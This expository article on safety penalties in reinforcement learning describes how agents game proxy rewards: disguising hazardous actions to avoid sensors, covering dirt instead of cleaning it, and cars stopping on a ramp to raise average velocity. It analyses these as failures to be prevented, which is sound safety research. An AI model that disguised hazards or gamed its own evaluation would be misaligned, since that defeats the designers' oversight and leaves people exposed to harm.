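# Safety penalties in agent training: penalizing warning signs compared with penalizing estimated risk

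## What a safety penalty sees, and how an agent can respond

A safety penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an agent's score during training whenever something happens that they associate with danger. Engineers use such penalties on robots, developers use them on language models, and social media companies do something similar when they hide posts that contain a banned word. Danger is hard to measure directly, so they all penalize something measurable that usually accompanies it, such as speed, a word, or the score of a classifier (a program that sorts cases, here into harmful and harmless). The penalty can teach an agent to stop the dangerous behavior, or to continue it in a form that the measurement misses. Some designers instead penalize an estimate of the harm, computed from what is likely to follow each action. That estimate can also be wrong, but under different conditions.

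### From reward to behavior

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and scoring. As Murphy (2024) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent acts in an environment and receives a new observation after each action. It chooses actions by a rule called its policy. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of those numbers.

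Suppose a motorized cart carries supplies around a hospital. Its designers give it points for each delivery and subtract some for each minute it takes. At first the cart's policy is close to random. The training algorithm has the cart make many trips, adds up the points for each, and changes the policy so that actions that preceded high totals become more probable and actions that preceded low totals become less probable. It repeats this cycle, often for millions of steps. The point totals are the only feedback used to change the policy, and they contain no information about what the deliveries are for.

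A penalty is subtracted from the same sum. If driving fast earns 7 points for saving time and incurs 5 points in penalties, training makes fast driving more common. If the penalty rises to 8, fast driving becomes rarer. How often the penalty is applied matters as much as its size, because training responds to the average. If the penalty of 8 applies to only half of the fast trips, it averages 4 points per trip, and training makes fast driving more common again.

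Choosing the size is awkward, and constrained reinforcement learning is a way around the choice. The designers keep the safety cost in a separate account and set a budget for it. If $r$ is the reward at each step, $c$ the cost and $d$ the budget, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

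Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the situation and the action at step $t$, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that may happen under the policy, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1, which makes later steps count for less. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tests for safe reinforcement learning, gives the practical reason for this format. With an ordinary penalty, the designer has to balance performance against safety by hand, whereas with a budget, the training finds the balance. It also notes that this is only the most common version, and that stricter ones limit the cost at every step. Because the common version limits an average, a policy may run up a large cost on one trip as long as the others make up for it.

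The usual way of solving the problem turns the budget back into a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\big[J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big].$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$. According to *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), $\lambda$ tends to rise while the policy is over budget and fall while it is under. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that solving this version is equivalent to solving the original problem, provided that at least one policy stays strictly within the budget. A safety budget is therefore a penalty whose size the algorithm sets. Its effect on safety still depends on what the designers chose to count as $c$.

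### Hazard, signal and modeled risk

Suppose the hospital has a narrow passage where nurses step out of side doors. Driving fast through it at midday is a hazard, meaning an action or state that can lead to harm, whether or not anything detects it. This follows the IEC, the international standards body for electrical equipment, which defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm".

Now the designers put a speed sensor in the passage and take off points whenever its reading passes a limit. The reading is a signal, a measurable quantity that triggers a penalty. A high reading usually coincides with the hazard, but the sensor can make two kinds of error. It penalizes a cart speeding through an empty passage at three in the morning, though no one is in danger. It also misses a slow cart at noon whose load is stacked so high that it hides a child behind it. Two numbers describe how well a signal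 tracks a hazard. The detection rate is the share of hazardous cases that the signal flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Modeled risk is an estimate of how likely an action is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, computed from a model of what follows the action. For an action $a$ in situation $s$ it sums over the possible outcomes $o$:

$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid s,a)\times \text{Severity}(o).$$

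Suppose a fast pass at midday has a 1 in 100 chance of bumping someone (severity 1) and a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a bone (severity 50). The risk is 0.01 × 1 + 0.001 × 50 = 0.06, and the broken bone accounts for five sixths of it despite being ten times less likely than the bump. At night each chance is a hundred times smaller, so the risk is 0.0006. A penalty on speed is the same for both passes.

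Safety engineers define risk in nearly this way. Electropedia (2013), the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the EU's AI Act uses the same wording, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Neither definition specifies how to combine the two. One option is to multiply them, which gives risk as a statistical expectation value, one of several meanings of the word listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. According to the encyclopedia, people commonly measure the severity of an accident by the number of deaths. On that scale, the broken bone in the passage would have zero severity, so the choice of severities determines much of what the agent learns.

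*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (Zhang and Guo, 2022) uses such a penalty in training. It starts with a cost of 1 when a simulated robot enters an unsafe state, for instance by falling over, and 0 otherwise. This cost gives no warning before the robot reaches the unsafe state. Zhang and Guo therefore train a classifier, on the robot's own unsafe experience, to predict the probability $p$ that an action will lead to an unsafe state, and they replace the reward $r$ at every step with $r-\lambda p$. The agent is then penalized for approaching a fall as well as for falling. The probability $p$ does not reflect severity, since all unsafe states count alike. It is modeled risk, even though it comes from a classifier, because the classifier is trained to predict a consequence of the action. A classifier that recognizes what dangerous actions look like would provide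 a signal instead.

In training, designers use both warning signs and estimated risk as proxies for what they care about, which is people not getting hurt.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with exams. Students who know more usually get higher marks, but a student under enough pressure to get high marks may find ways to raise them without learning more, such as cheating.

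*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable, and the proxy can be raised as far as one likes without lowering the true reward. The paper's main theorem is that almost no unhackable pairs exist when the agent may choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random with any probabilities. In that case, the two rewards must either rank all policies identically, or one of them must be the same for every policy, which gives the agent nothing to learn from.

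Two rewards that never reverse each other must rank all policies alike. The argument is short for agents that can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. Such an agent can follow a policy that is best under both rewards with some probability, and otherwise follow one that is worst under both. Varying the probability gives a range of mixtures from worst to best. Any other policy ties with some mixture under the true reward and with some mixture under the proxy. If those two mixtures differed in rank, one reward would place the policy above a mixture between them and the other would place it below, which is a reversal. The two mixtures must therefore match for every policy, so the rankings agree. Skalse and colleagues need a different proof to reach the same conclusion for policies without memory.

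This result is strong, but the property it concerns is strict. A single reversal anywhere makes a pair hackable, even if training would never find the two policies, and Skalse and colleagues say that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They also show that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the agent has only a finite list of policies. (A later paper, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), adds a small technical condition missing from their statement of this.) In one of their examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is harmless, but rewarding it for only one is not, because cleaning that room alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two. Leaving things out of the reward is tolerable as long as they matter no more in total than any single thing left in.

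Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated thousands of small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, drew a true reward for each at random, and made a series of proxies at increasing distances from it. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and later fell. I would not apply that percentage to other settings, because results from random rewards in toy environments are little guide to how often a carefully chosen safety penalty will fail. Their explanation for the fall generalizes better.

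*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Random rewards in toy worlds say little about how often a carefully chosen safety penalty will fail, but the explanation for the fall carries over better."*

The explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point inside a many-sided solid, with coordinates that record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward corresponds to a direction, and training moves the point in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point less than a right angle apart, training on the proxy improves both at first. Then the point reaches a wall of the solid and has to slide along it, which can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. With harder optimization, the point runs into more walls. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping early that requires an upper limit on the angle between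 the two rewards. The rule prevented the drop in true reward in all their experiments, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) uses economics to reach the related result that a well-optimized agent with limited effort will put too little of it into any quality its evaluation leaves out.

### Four ways to make a delivery

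The hospital cart has four options on each trip. It can take the hazardous passage openly, which earns a reward of 10 and trips the sensor 90% of the time. It can disguise its use of the passage, which takes longer and lowers the reward to 9. The disguise reduces the chance of tripping the sensor to 10% but leaves the danger unchanged. The cart can also take the safe route around, which earns 6 and sets off a false alarm 5% of the time, or stay where it is and earn 0. If each flag subtracts a penalty $P$, the average rewards are $10-0.9P$, $9-0.1P$, $6-0.05P$ and 0.

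| Option | P = 1 | P = 20 | P = 80 | P = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open shortcut | **9.1** | −8 | −62 | −125 |
| Disguised shortcut | 8.9 | **7** | 1 | −6 |
| Safe route | 5.95 | 5 | **2** | −1.5 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The cart takes the open shortcut when the penalty is below 1.25, the disguised shortcut from 1.25 to 60, and the safe route from 60 to 120. Above 120, it stops making deliveries.

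A designer is most likely to be misled in the range from 1.25 to 60. The share of trips flagged falls from 90% to 10%, but the cart still goes through the passage on every trip. This is signal avoidance, behavior that stops triggering the penalty while the hazard remains. A designer who had tested the sensor on open shortcuts would have measured a detection rate of 90%. After training, the same unchanged sensor detects only 10% of hazardous trips, because all of them are now disguised.

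A budget for flags gives the same result. If the designer allows one flag per ten trips, the best policy is to take the disguised shortcut every time, which uses up the budget exactly and earns 9. To get the safe route on every trip, the designer has to cut the budget to 5%, the safe route's false alarm rate. Below 5%, the cart has to skip some deliveries.

A high enough penalty works here, but only because the sensor flags the safe route less often than the disguised shortcut (5% against 10%). If the false alarm rate were 7%, the safe route would overtake the disguised shortcut only at a penalty of 100. By then both routes would have negative value and the cart would already have stopped, so no penalty would make the safe route the best choice.

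If a risk estimate replaces the sensor and flags the disguised shortcut 80% of the time, with the other flag rates unchanged, the disguised shortcut's net reward is $9-0.8P$. The open shortcut beats it at penalties below 10 and the safe route beats it at penalties above 4, so it is never the best option. The cart switches straight from the open shortcut to the safe route at a penalty of about 4.7 and stays there until 120. With a budget of one flag per ten trips, it takes the safe route on sixteen trips out of seventeen. Any flag rate above about 69% on the disguised shortcut is enough to make disguise pointless, given how much it reduces the reward. If disguise didn't reduce the reward, the estimate would have to flag the disguised shortcut as often as the open one.

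### What the example takes for granted

The flag rates here are fixed, but they may change in training. If practice lowered the sensor's flag rate on the disguised shortcut from 10% to 5%, that shortcut would score 3 points more than the safe route, whatever the size of the penalty. Designers can raise the rate by improving the sensor.

The cart also finds its best option, which agents in real training often fail to do. A cart that never tried the disguised shortcut would switch to the safe route at 4.7 under the plain sensor too. But Skalse and colleagues note that better optimization often suddenly changes the kind of behavior an agent shows, so a penalty that worked on a weak learner may fail on a stronger one.

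The largest assumption is that the risk model is right about the disguised shortcut. If the model understates the danger of an action, training will favor that action for the same reason it favored whatever the sensor missed. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of the theorem on proxy rewards. Over the same broad sets of policies, any model of what follows an action will rank some pair of policies incorrectly, unless it ranks all of them correctly or ranks them all equally. For world models, limiting the comparison to a finite list of policies does not guarantee that other exceptions exist.

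The paper limits how large these ranking reversals can be, and the limit depends on how far ahead the model has to predict. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a model whose predicted probabilities are off by at most 0.001 at each step, a planning horizon of about 10 steps allows a reversal of up to roughly 0.1 points, or 1% of the highest possible total. A horizon of 100 steps allows up to 10 points, or 10%. Actual reversals may be much smaller. A model therefore needs less accuracy to predict whether someone will step out of a door in the next few seconds than to follow the cart through a whole shift.

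## Speed limits and sensor readings in simulated control tasks

Most research on safe reinforcement learning takes place in simulators, where a robot can crash thousands of times without breaking anything and the program can compute the safety cost at every step. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues use five kinds of cost, which apply when a robot enters or touches a hazard, exceeds a speed limit, rises above a height limit, touches the floor with the wrong limb, or leaves the permitted area. Some are yes/no costs, which are the same for slight and severe violations, while others increase with the size of the violation.

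| Task | What incurs the cost | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, Push | Touching a solid obstacle | Yes/no |
| Goal, Push | Being inside a round hazard zone | Grows toward the center |
| Goal, Push | Being inside a square hazard zone | Yes/no |
| Circle | Leaving the permitted area | Yes/no |
| Velocity | Exceeding the speed limit | Yes/no, with an optional version that grows |
| Height | Rising above a low ceiling | Grows |
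| Pathway | Putting a foot in a hazard zone | Grows with the square of the depth |
| Reach | Touching a hazard with the arm | Yes/no for each hazard |
| Lift | Putting a restricted foot on the floor | Yes/no for each foot |

These costs change behavior, sometimes with little loss in performance. In one episode of Goal, where the robot must reach targets scattered among hazard zones, an agent trained on reward alone drove straight through the zones and reached 33 targets. An agent trained with the cost went around most of them and still reached 31.

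### What a speed limit leaves out

In the Velocity task, a simulated humanoid runs forward under a speed limit of 1.41 meters per second at the easiest level and 0.71 at the hardest. Tomilin and colleagues derived these limits from the speed the robot reaches without any constraint, so they don't reflect what speed would hurt someone.

Suppose the humanoid receives a reward equal to its speed at each step, minus a penalty $\lambda$ whenever it moves faster than 1.41 m/s. Moving at 3 m/s scores $3-\lambda$, moving at 1.4 m/s scores 1.4, and moving at 0.5 m/s scores 0.5. Any penalty above 1.6 makes 1.4 m/s the best of the three. Raising the penalty to 1,000 doesn't change this, because the two slower speeds aren't penalized. 1.4 m/s is still the best choice if a person steps out 30 centimeters ahead, because the score depends only on speed.

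The optional version of the cost, $\max(0, v-1.41)$, has the same gap because it is also zero below the limit, and it differs only above it. CRAX counts a policy as safe if its cost per episode stays below 25. With a yes/no cost of 1 per step, this allows about 25 steps over the limit at any speed, so the agent does best to take them at full speed. The growing cost allows about 250 steps at 0.1 m/s over the limit, but only 12 at 2 m/s over.

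A penalty on modeled risk would instead depend on how fast the robot would hit the person ahead. If the robot can brake at 2 m/s², it needs $v^2/4$ meters to stop. From 1.4 m/s it would hit someone 30 centimeters away at about 0.87 m/s, while from anything below 1.1 m/s it would stop in time. If the penalty is 10 times the square of the impact speed, running at 1.4 m/s scores 1.4 − 7.6 = −6.2, and the best speed is about 1.1 m/s. With the person ten meters away, even 3 m/s incurs no penalty. The designer no longer has to choose a speed limit but does have to model the braking accurately. If the robot can actually brake at only 1 m/s², the same policy, running at 1.1 m/s, hits the person at almost 0.8 m/s.

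Hazard zones have the opposite gap, because their cost depends on the robot's position and not its speed. CRAX's simplest robot acts every 0.008 seconds. Suppose it crosses the middle of a round zone 40 centimeters wide, where the cost per step rises linearly from 0 at the edge to 1 at the center. At 1 m/s the crossing takes 50 steps and the total cost is 25. At 2 m/s it takes 25 steps and the total is 12.5, so an agent that has to cross the zone can halve its cost by going twice as fast.

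Benchmark scores cannot reveal such gaps because the researchers measure safety with the same penalty they use in training. To detect signal avoidance, they must separately count the outcomes the designer cares about.

### A cleaning robot and its dirt sensor

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) keeps such a count for a robot on a grid of 25 cells, four with dirt and one with a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time, or it can cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. The true objective is the number of units that reach the bin, which the robot never receives in training. The task involves no danger, but the sensor reading is a proxy, just as a speed reading is.

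Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that always covered dirt had an average sensor reading of 24.0 out of 24 and an average of 0 deliveries. The policy that always carried dirt to the bin averaged a reading of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries. The sensor readings therefore don't distinguish the two policies, and covering takes less work.

Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor reading for 500 episodes of 40 steps, on one fixed layout. The trained agent covered two units of dirt, delivered nothing, and reached a reading of 23. An agent could also raise the reading by picking up dirt and never delivering it, since the cell looks clean as soon as the dirt leaves the floor.

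The remedy was to penalize these two behaviors. The agent gets a penalty of 1 each time it covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Training subtracts twice the total penalty from the reward. Covering dirt now gains 1 point from the sensor but loses 2 to the penalty, for a net loss of 1. The agent trained with this penalty reached the same sensor reading of 23, covered no dirt and delivered two units out of four.

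This is a real improvement, but the penalty was not its only cause. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every batch of its training data came from 20 demonstrations of actual cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back toward the first agent's level even though the penalty was still in place. The penalty removed the incentive for covering, but the agent also needed examples to find the longer sequence of actions that ends at the bin. Osei did not test demonstrations without the penalty.

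Osei also writes that the second agent neither hid nor abandoned dirt. Because it covered nothing, its recorded cost of 1 means it ended the episode still holding a unit of dirt. The timing of the penalty may have contributed, because training discounts later points by 5% per step, and a loss of 2 points that comes 14 or more steps after a pickup therefore weighs less than the point gained at once. Holding the dirt can then be better than leaving it on the floor, though delivering it is still the better option.

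### The guarantee and its limits

For this grid, Osei proves an exact relation between the three quantities. Over any episode,

$$\text{gain in sensor reading} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}.$$

The proof follows each unit of dirt. If the robot covers it, the reading and the cost both rise by 1. If the robot delivers it, the reading and the deliveries both rise by 1. If the robot is left holding it, the reading and the cost rise by 1 again. The robot can carry only one unit, so nothing counts twice. (Osei reports that both trained agents satisfied the relation exactly, though the figures for the first do not quite fit: a reading of 23 means three cleared cells, and the accounting lists two.)

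The guarantee follows by rearranging. If some mechanism stops the agent from exceeding a total cost of $K$, then in every episode deliveries are at least the gain in the sensor reading minus $K$. With $K=0$, every gain in the reading corresponds to a real delivery. Osei did not train an agent under such a cap, and the penalty in the experiment only discourages cost. A robot that never moves also satisfies the guarantee, because its sensor reading does not improve and the guarantee then requires no deliveries.

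The more serious limit is that the proof needs a complete list of the ways dirt can disappear from the sensor's count. Osei had such a list, having built the world. But if the grid also had a door, the robot could sweep dirt through it, and each sweep would raise the reading by 1 without a delivery or a penalty. A robot that swept out all four units would get a perfect reading with no penalty and zero deliveries, while the guarantee would wrongly imply four deliveries. The penalty would not discourage this, and might encourage it by ruling out the rug as an alternative.

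A designer could close every such route by penalizing the difference between the sensor's gain and the contents of the bin. But that requires weighing the bin, and a designer who can weigh the bin can reward deliveries directly. A penalty based on known exploits is useful when the true objective is too difficult to measure during training, but that is also when the designer is least likely to notice a new exploit. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, make a similar objection to constrained reinforcement learning in general, that it moves the difficulty from writing a reward to writing constraints.

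Laidlaw and colleagues' own method penalizes unfamiliar behavior instead. It starts from a base policy that behaves acceptably and, during training, subtracts a penalty that grows as the agent's situations and actions become less like those of the base policy. A cleaning robot whose base policy is honest would be penalized for using the rug or the door, even if nobody had listed either, because honest cleaning involves neither. In their tests, which included traffic control and blood glucose control, this type of penalty led to better true performance. It also penalizes useful behavior that the base policy lacks, so the designer still has to decide how much novelty to allow.

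### Average speed in place of travel time

The traffic task in those tests comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), a study of how proxies fail as agents become more capable. In one version, an agent controls automated cars that join a highway from an on-ramp, among simulated human drivers. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average velocity of all the cars. Laidlaw and colleagues found that higher average velocity goes with shorter commutes when the automated cars drive roughly as people do.

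Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on the proxy. With smaller networks, the automated cars merged and slowed the highway traffic a little. With larger ones, they stopped on the ramp and stayed there. The cars on the highway no longer had to make room, so average velocity rose, but the average commute took longer.

An invented example shows how average velocity and average travel time can both rise. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges, all 21 travel at 22 m/s and take about 45 seconds per kilometer. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 m/s and take 40 seconds per kilometer. Average velocity rises from 22 to 23.8 m/s, but once the stopped car has waited five minutes, average travel time is already above 52 seconds. It keeps growing because the stopped car's travel time has no upper limit, while the car's effect on average velocity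 is limited because its speed counts as zero however long it waits.

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments and found that five led to lower true rewards as networks grew. The drop was abrupt in four of the five. Three of those four were in traffic control, where the proxies replaced commute time with velocity, measured velocity only near the merge, or penalized lane changes too little. The fourth was in a simulated pandemic, where the proxy ignored the political cost of restrictions and the larger network imposed them well before any visible signs of infection.

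Tests of the velocity reward on small networks would therefore show cars merging normally and give no warning. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. In the velocity case, the best of three detectors ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A health-risk index is also a proxy

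The fifth harmful proxy was an index of health risk. A simulated patient with type 1 diabetes eats meals and wears a glucose monitor, and the agent gives the patient insulin every five minutes. Too little insulin leads to high blood glucose and long-term damage, and too much leads to low blood glucose, which can cause coma or death. Medical researchers developed the index to rate how dangerous a glucose level is. The simulator computes the effects of each dose, so an agent that learns to keep the index low is minimizing something close to modeled risk.

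The index worked as intended in that larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low glucose more than smaller ones did, but they also used more insulin. Pan and colleagues take the point of view of a patient with little money and define the true objective as the expected total cost of insulin and hospital visits, pricing an emergency visit at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32. The larger networks' treatment was worse by that measure.

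At those prices, one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units of insulin. The larger network's treatment cost more overall, so its extra insulin must have prevented fewer than one visit per 4,200 units. The index gave the agent no reason to use less, because any reduction in risk improves the index and the price of insulin is left out. The patient's true objective is also a sum of probabilities times severities, but it measures severity in dollars and includes the price of treatment. The best dose can therefore differ between the two measures even when both use the same probability of an emergency.

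Whether this counts as a failure depends on which objective is taken as the true one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the same simulator but reverse the roles, making the patient's health the true objective and the cost of treatment the proxy. An agent trained on cost then sacrifices the patient's health to save money. The glucose case therefore does not show that a risk index endangers patients, or that a simpler signal would have served them better. It does show that a designer who uses a risk estimate must still decide which consequences to include in it.

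The risk index was not a sufficient reward on its own, even when health was the only concern. The task originally comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020), which used the negative of the index as the reward. Every reading therefore subtracts points, and a patient who survives the day accumulates 288 deductions. The simulation ends early if glucose reaches a lethal extreme, so an agent could reduce its total loss by killing the patient quickly. Fox and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty of 100,000 for reaching such an extreme.

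With that correction, the median risk on 30 simulated patients fell from 8.34 under standard control algorithms to 4.24, and the total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 days to 6. Fox and colleagues also tried rewarding time in a healthy glucose range, and found that the risk index led to fewer lows. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) also reports a problem with rewarding time in range. Its yes/no reward gave too little information at high glucose levels, and the agent sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. Like the yes/no speed limit, this reward scores being slightly out of range the same as being far out of range.

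Designers still add corrections by hand. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) combines a clinical risk index with a penalty of 15,000 for any action that leads to a predicted glucose level of 39 or below (70 is already low).

### Costs learned from labeled behavior

People may recognize unsafe behavior even when a cost for it is hard to write down. A self-driving car's designers, for example, would struggle to define an aggressive lane change but could point one out in a recording. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes a way to learn a cost from such judgments. An evaluator looks at a recording of the agent's behavior, whole or in segments, and labels the recording or segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it.

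The difficulty is working out which moment earned the label. Chirra and colleagues give every moment the label of the recording it belongs to and train a classifier on the result. Let $d_b(s,a)$ be how often an action in a given situation appears in unsafe recordings, and $d_g(s,a)$ how often it appears in safe ones. With enough data, the learned cost is

$$c(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d_b(s,a) > d_g(s,a),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

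An unsafe action never appears in a safe recording, so it always gets a cost of 1. A harmless action can get one too. If the hospital cart uses an empty corridor on ten trips and later does something dangerous on six of them, the learned cost also penalizes using the corridor. The learned cost can therefore be too high but never too low, so a policy that stays within budget under it also stays within budget under the true cost. This holds only if the labels are correct and the recordings cover every situation the agent can reach, so the guarantee doesn't apply to exploits that nobody has seen yet.

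In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the method came within about 80% of the best run of an agent trained on the true cost. However, the labels came from a script with access to the true cost, not from people. Labels for whole episodes were enough only in the simpler tasks. In the obstacle courses and driving scenarios, the evaluator had to label every moment, which is far more work for a person than watching a recording and judging it as a whole.

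Another approach is to learn costs from judgments about which of two recordings is safer. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) found in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that the standard way of learning from such comparisons underestimates rare disasters. It can rank every recording correctly and still be wrong about how much worse the worst one is. Suppose nine trips have a true cost of 10 each and a tenth has a cost of 150. The average is 24, above a budget of 20. A model that gives the tenth trip a cost of 40 and gets the others right still ranks the trips correctly, but its average is 13, so training would accept the policy as safe.

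Li and colleagues respond by raising the learned cost of unsafe recordings further above the limit. They adjust the size of the increase until the predicted share of unsafe recordings matches the labeled share. The results below are from an obstacle course with a budget of 20.

| Source of the cost | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Standard comparisons | 24.26 | 26.97 |
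| Comparisons with the correction | 23.41 | 18.50 |
| Chirra and colleagues' method | 5.78 | 8.20 |

The result in the last row looks much worse than Chirra and colleagues' own result on a similar course, where their agent earned nearly as much reward as one trained on the true cost. In that experiment, they had labels for single moments and a budget of 40. Li and colleagues attribute the low reward in the last row to learning the cost from longer segments, which fits the corridor example.

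The corrected method also depended on new labels during training. When Li and colleagues trained the cost model in advance and did not update it, the agent's true cost on this course rose to 22.70, above the budget. The agent's behavior had changed during training, and the model had no labels for the new behavior. The labels for the robot and driving tasks came from the true cost, and the method assumes that evaluators make no mistakes.

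Real evaluators may not judge a recording's safety separately from the other things they like about it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that earlier methods rely on this separation, and describes an attempt to learn instead from preferences that mix several unknown objectives.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair a designer's existing proxy reward by repeatedly training an agent on it, comparing the agent's behavior with that of a reference policy, and learning a correction from the comparisons. Each round collects judgments on whatever exploit the latest agent has found, so the designer does not have to anticipate it. Using simulated judgments, they obtained agents that beat the reference policy in all three of the tasks they took from Pan and colleagues: traffic, pandemic and glucose. When they trained new agents for longer on the repaired rewards,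 with no further corrections, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the glucose task.

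## Robot arms near people: a speed cap compared with an injury model

Engineers who put a robot arm beside people must assume it will sometimes hit someone. The simplest precaution is to cap its speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) describes such a cap in the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2, a safety standard for industrial robot installations. The draft's reduced-speed mode treats any contact below 0.25 m/s, about a fifth of walking pace, as safe. The alternative is to estimate how a collision would injure the person and set the speed limit from that estimate.

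### Why speed is a useful warning sign

A controller can calculate the arm's speed from its joint sensors, without data about the people nearby. Speed also predicts injury well in some collisions. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran robots weighing 15 to 2,500 kg into a mechanical head at various speeds. According to DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007), extra mass made the blow more harmful only up to a point, beyond which the potential injury depended on speed alone.

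A short calculation explains this. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, treat a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass $m_R$, which is the mass a person would feel at the point of contact, and moves at speed $v$. The body part has mass $m_H$ and is at rest, and the spring is its soft tissue. As the robot presses in, it slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at $m_R v/(m_R+m_H)$. At that moment the tissue is at its most compressed and has absorbed the missing kinetic energy:

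$$E=\tfrac12\,\mu\,v^2, \qquad \mu=\frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}.$$

$\mu$ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses. For a head of 4.5 kg, it is about 3.5 kg when the robot weighs 15 kg and 4.5 kg when the robot weighs 2,500 kg. The second robot is 167 times as heavy but delivers only 30% more energy at the same speed. *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics*, by Park, Haddadin and colleagues, found the same leveling off in simulated blows to the head and concluded that speed is the dominant factor for typical industrial robots.

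### What the same speed can do

The arm's effective mass matters much more when the arm is light and the body part is heavy. If an arm with an effective mass of 2 kg hits a 40 kg torso at 0.25 m/s, the reduced mass is 80/42 = 1.9 kg and the contact energy is 0.06 J. With an effective mass of 20 kg, the reduced mass is 800/60 = 13.3 kg and the energy is 0.42 J, seven times as much. Since energy grows with the square of speed, the lighter arm could move $\sqrt{7}\approx 2.6$ times as fast, at 0.66 m/s, and deliver no more energy than the heavier one does at 0.25 m/s.

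A robot arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction in which it moves, so the same arm can be light in one direction and heavy in another. A speed cap doesn't account for these differences.

The speed cap also doesn't depend on whether the person can move away. If the torso is against a wall, it cannot recoil, and the tissue has to absorb all of the arm's kinetic energy, $\tfrac12 m_R v^2$. That energy no longer levels off as the robot gets heavier, and the 20 kg arm now delivers 0.63 J. According to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), the international contact limits use a chest stiffness of 25 N/mm and a force limit of 140 N. At that stiffness, the 20 kg arm produces a peak force of 177 N, which exceeds the limit, while the 2 kg arm at the same speed produces 56 N.

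Stopping on contact may not help a person whom a robot has pinned against a wall. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that the person may have no way to get free after the robot stops. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which a body part that could move freely had to be hit 5 to 20 times as fast as a pinned one to suffer serious skin injuries.

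Neither speed nor contact energy accounts for the shape of the contact surface. Zanella and colleagues note that, at the same energy, a needle causes sharp pain while a foam ball causes little or none. In their model, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed when pressure is the limiting factor. Contact energy is a better proxy for injury than speed in blunt collisions, but a penalty based on energy alone would treat a screwdriver and a cushion the same at equal energy.

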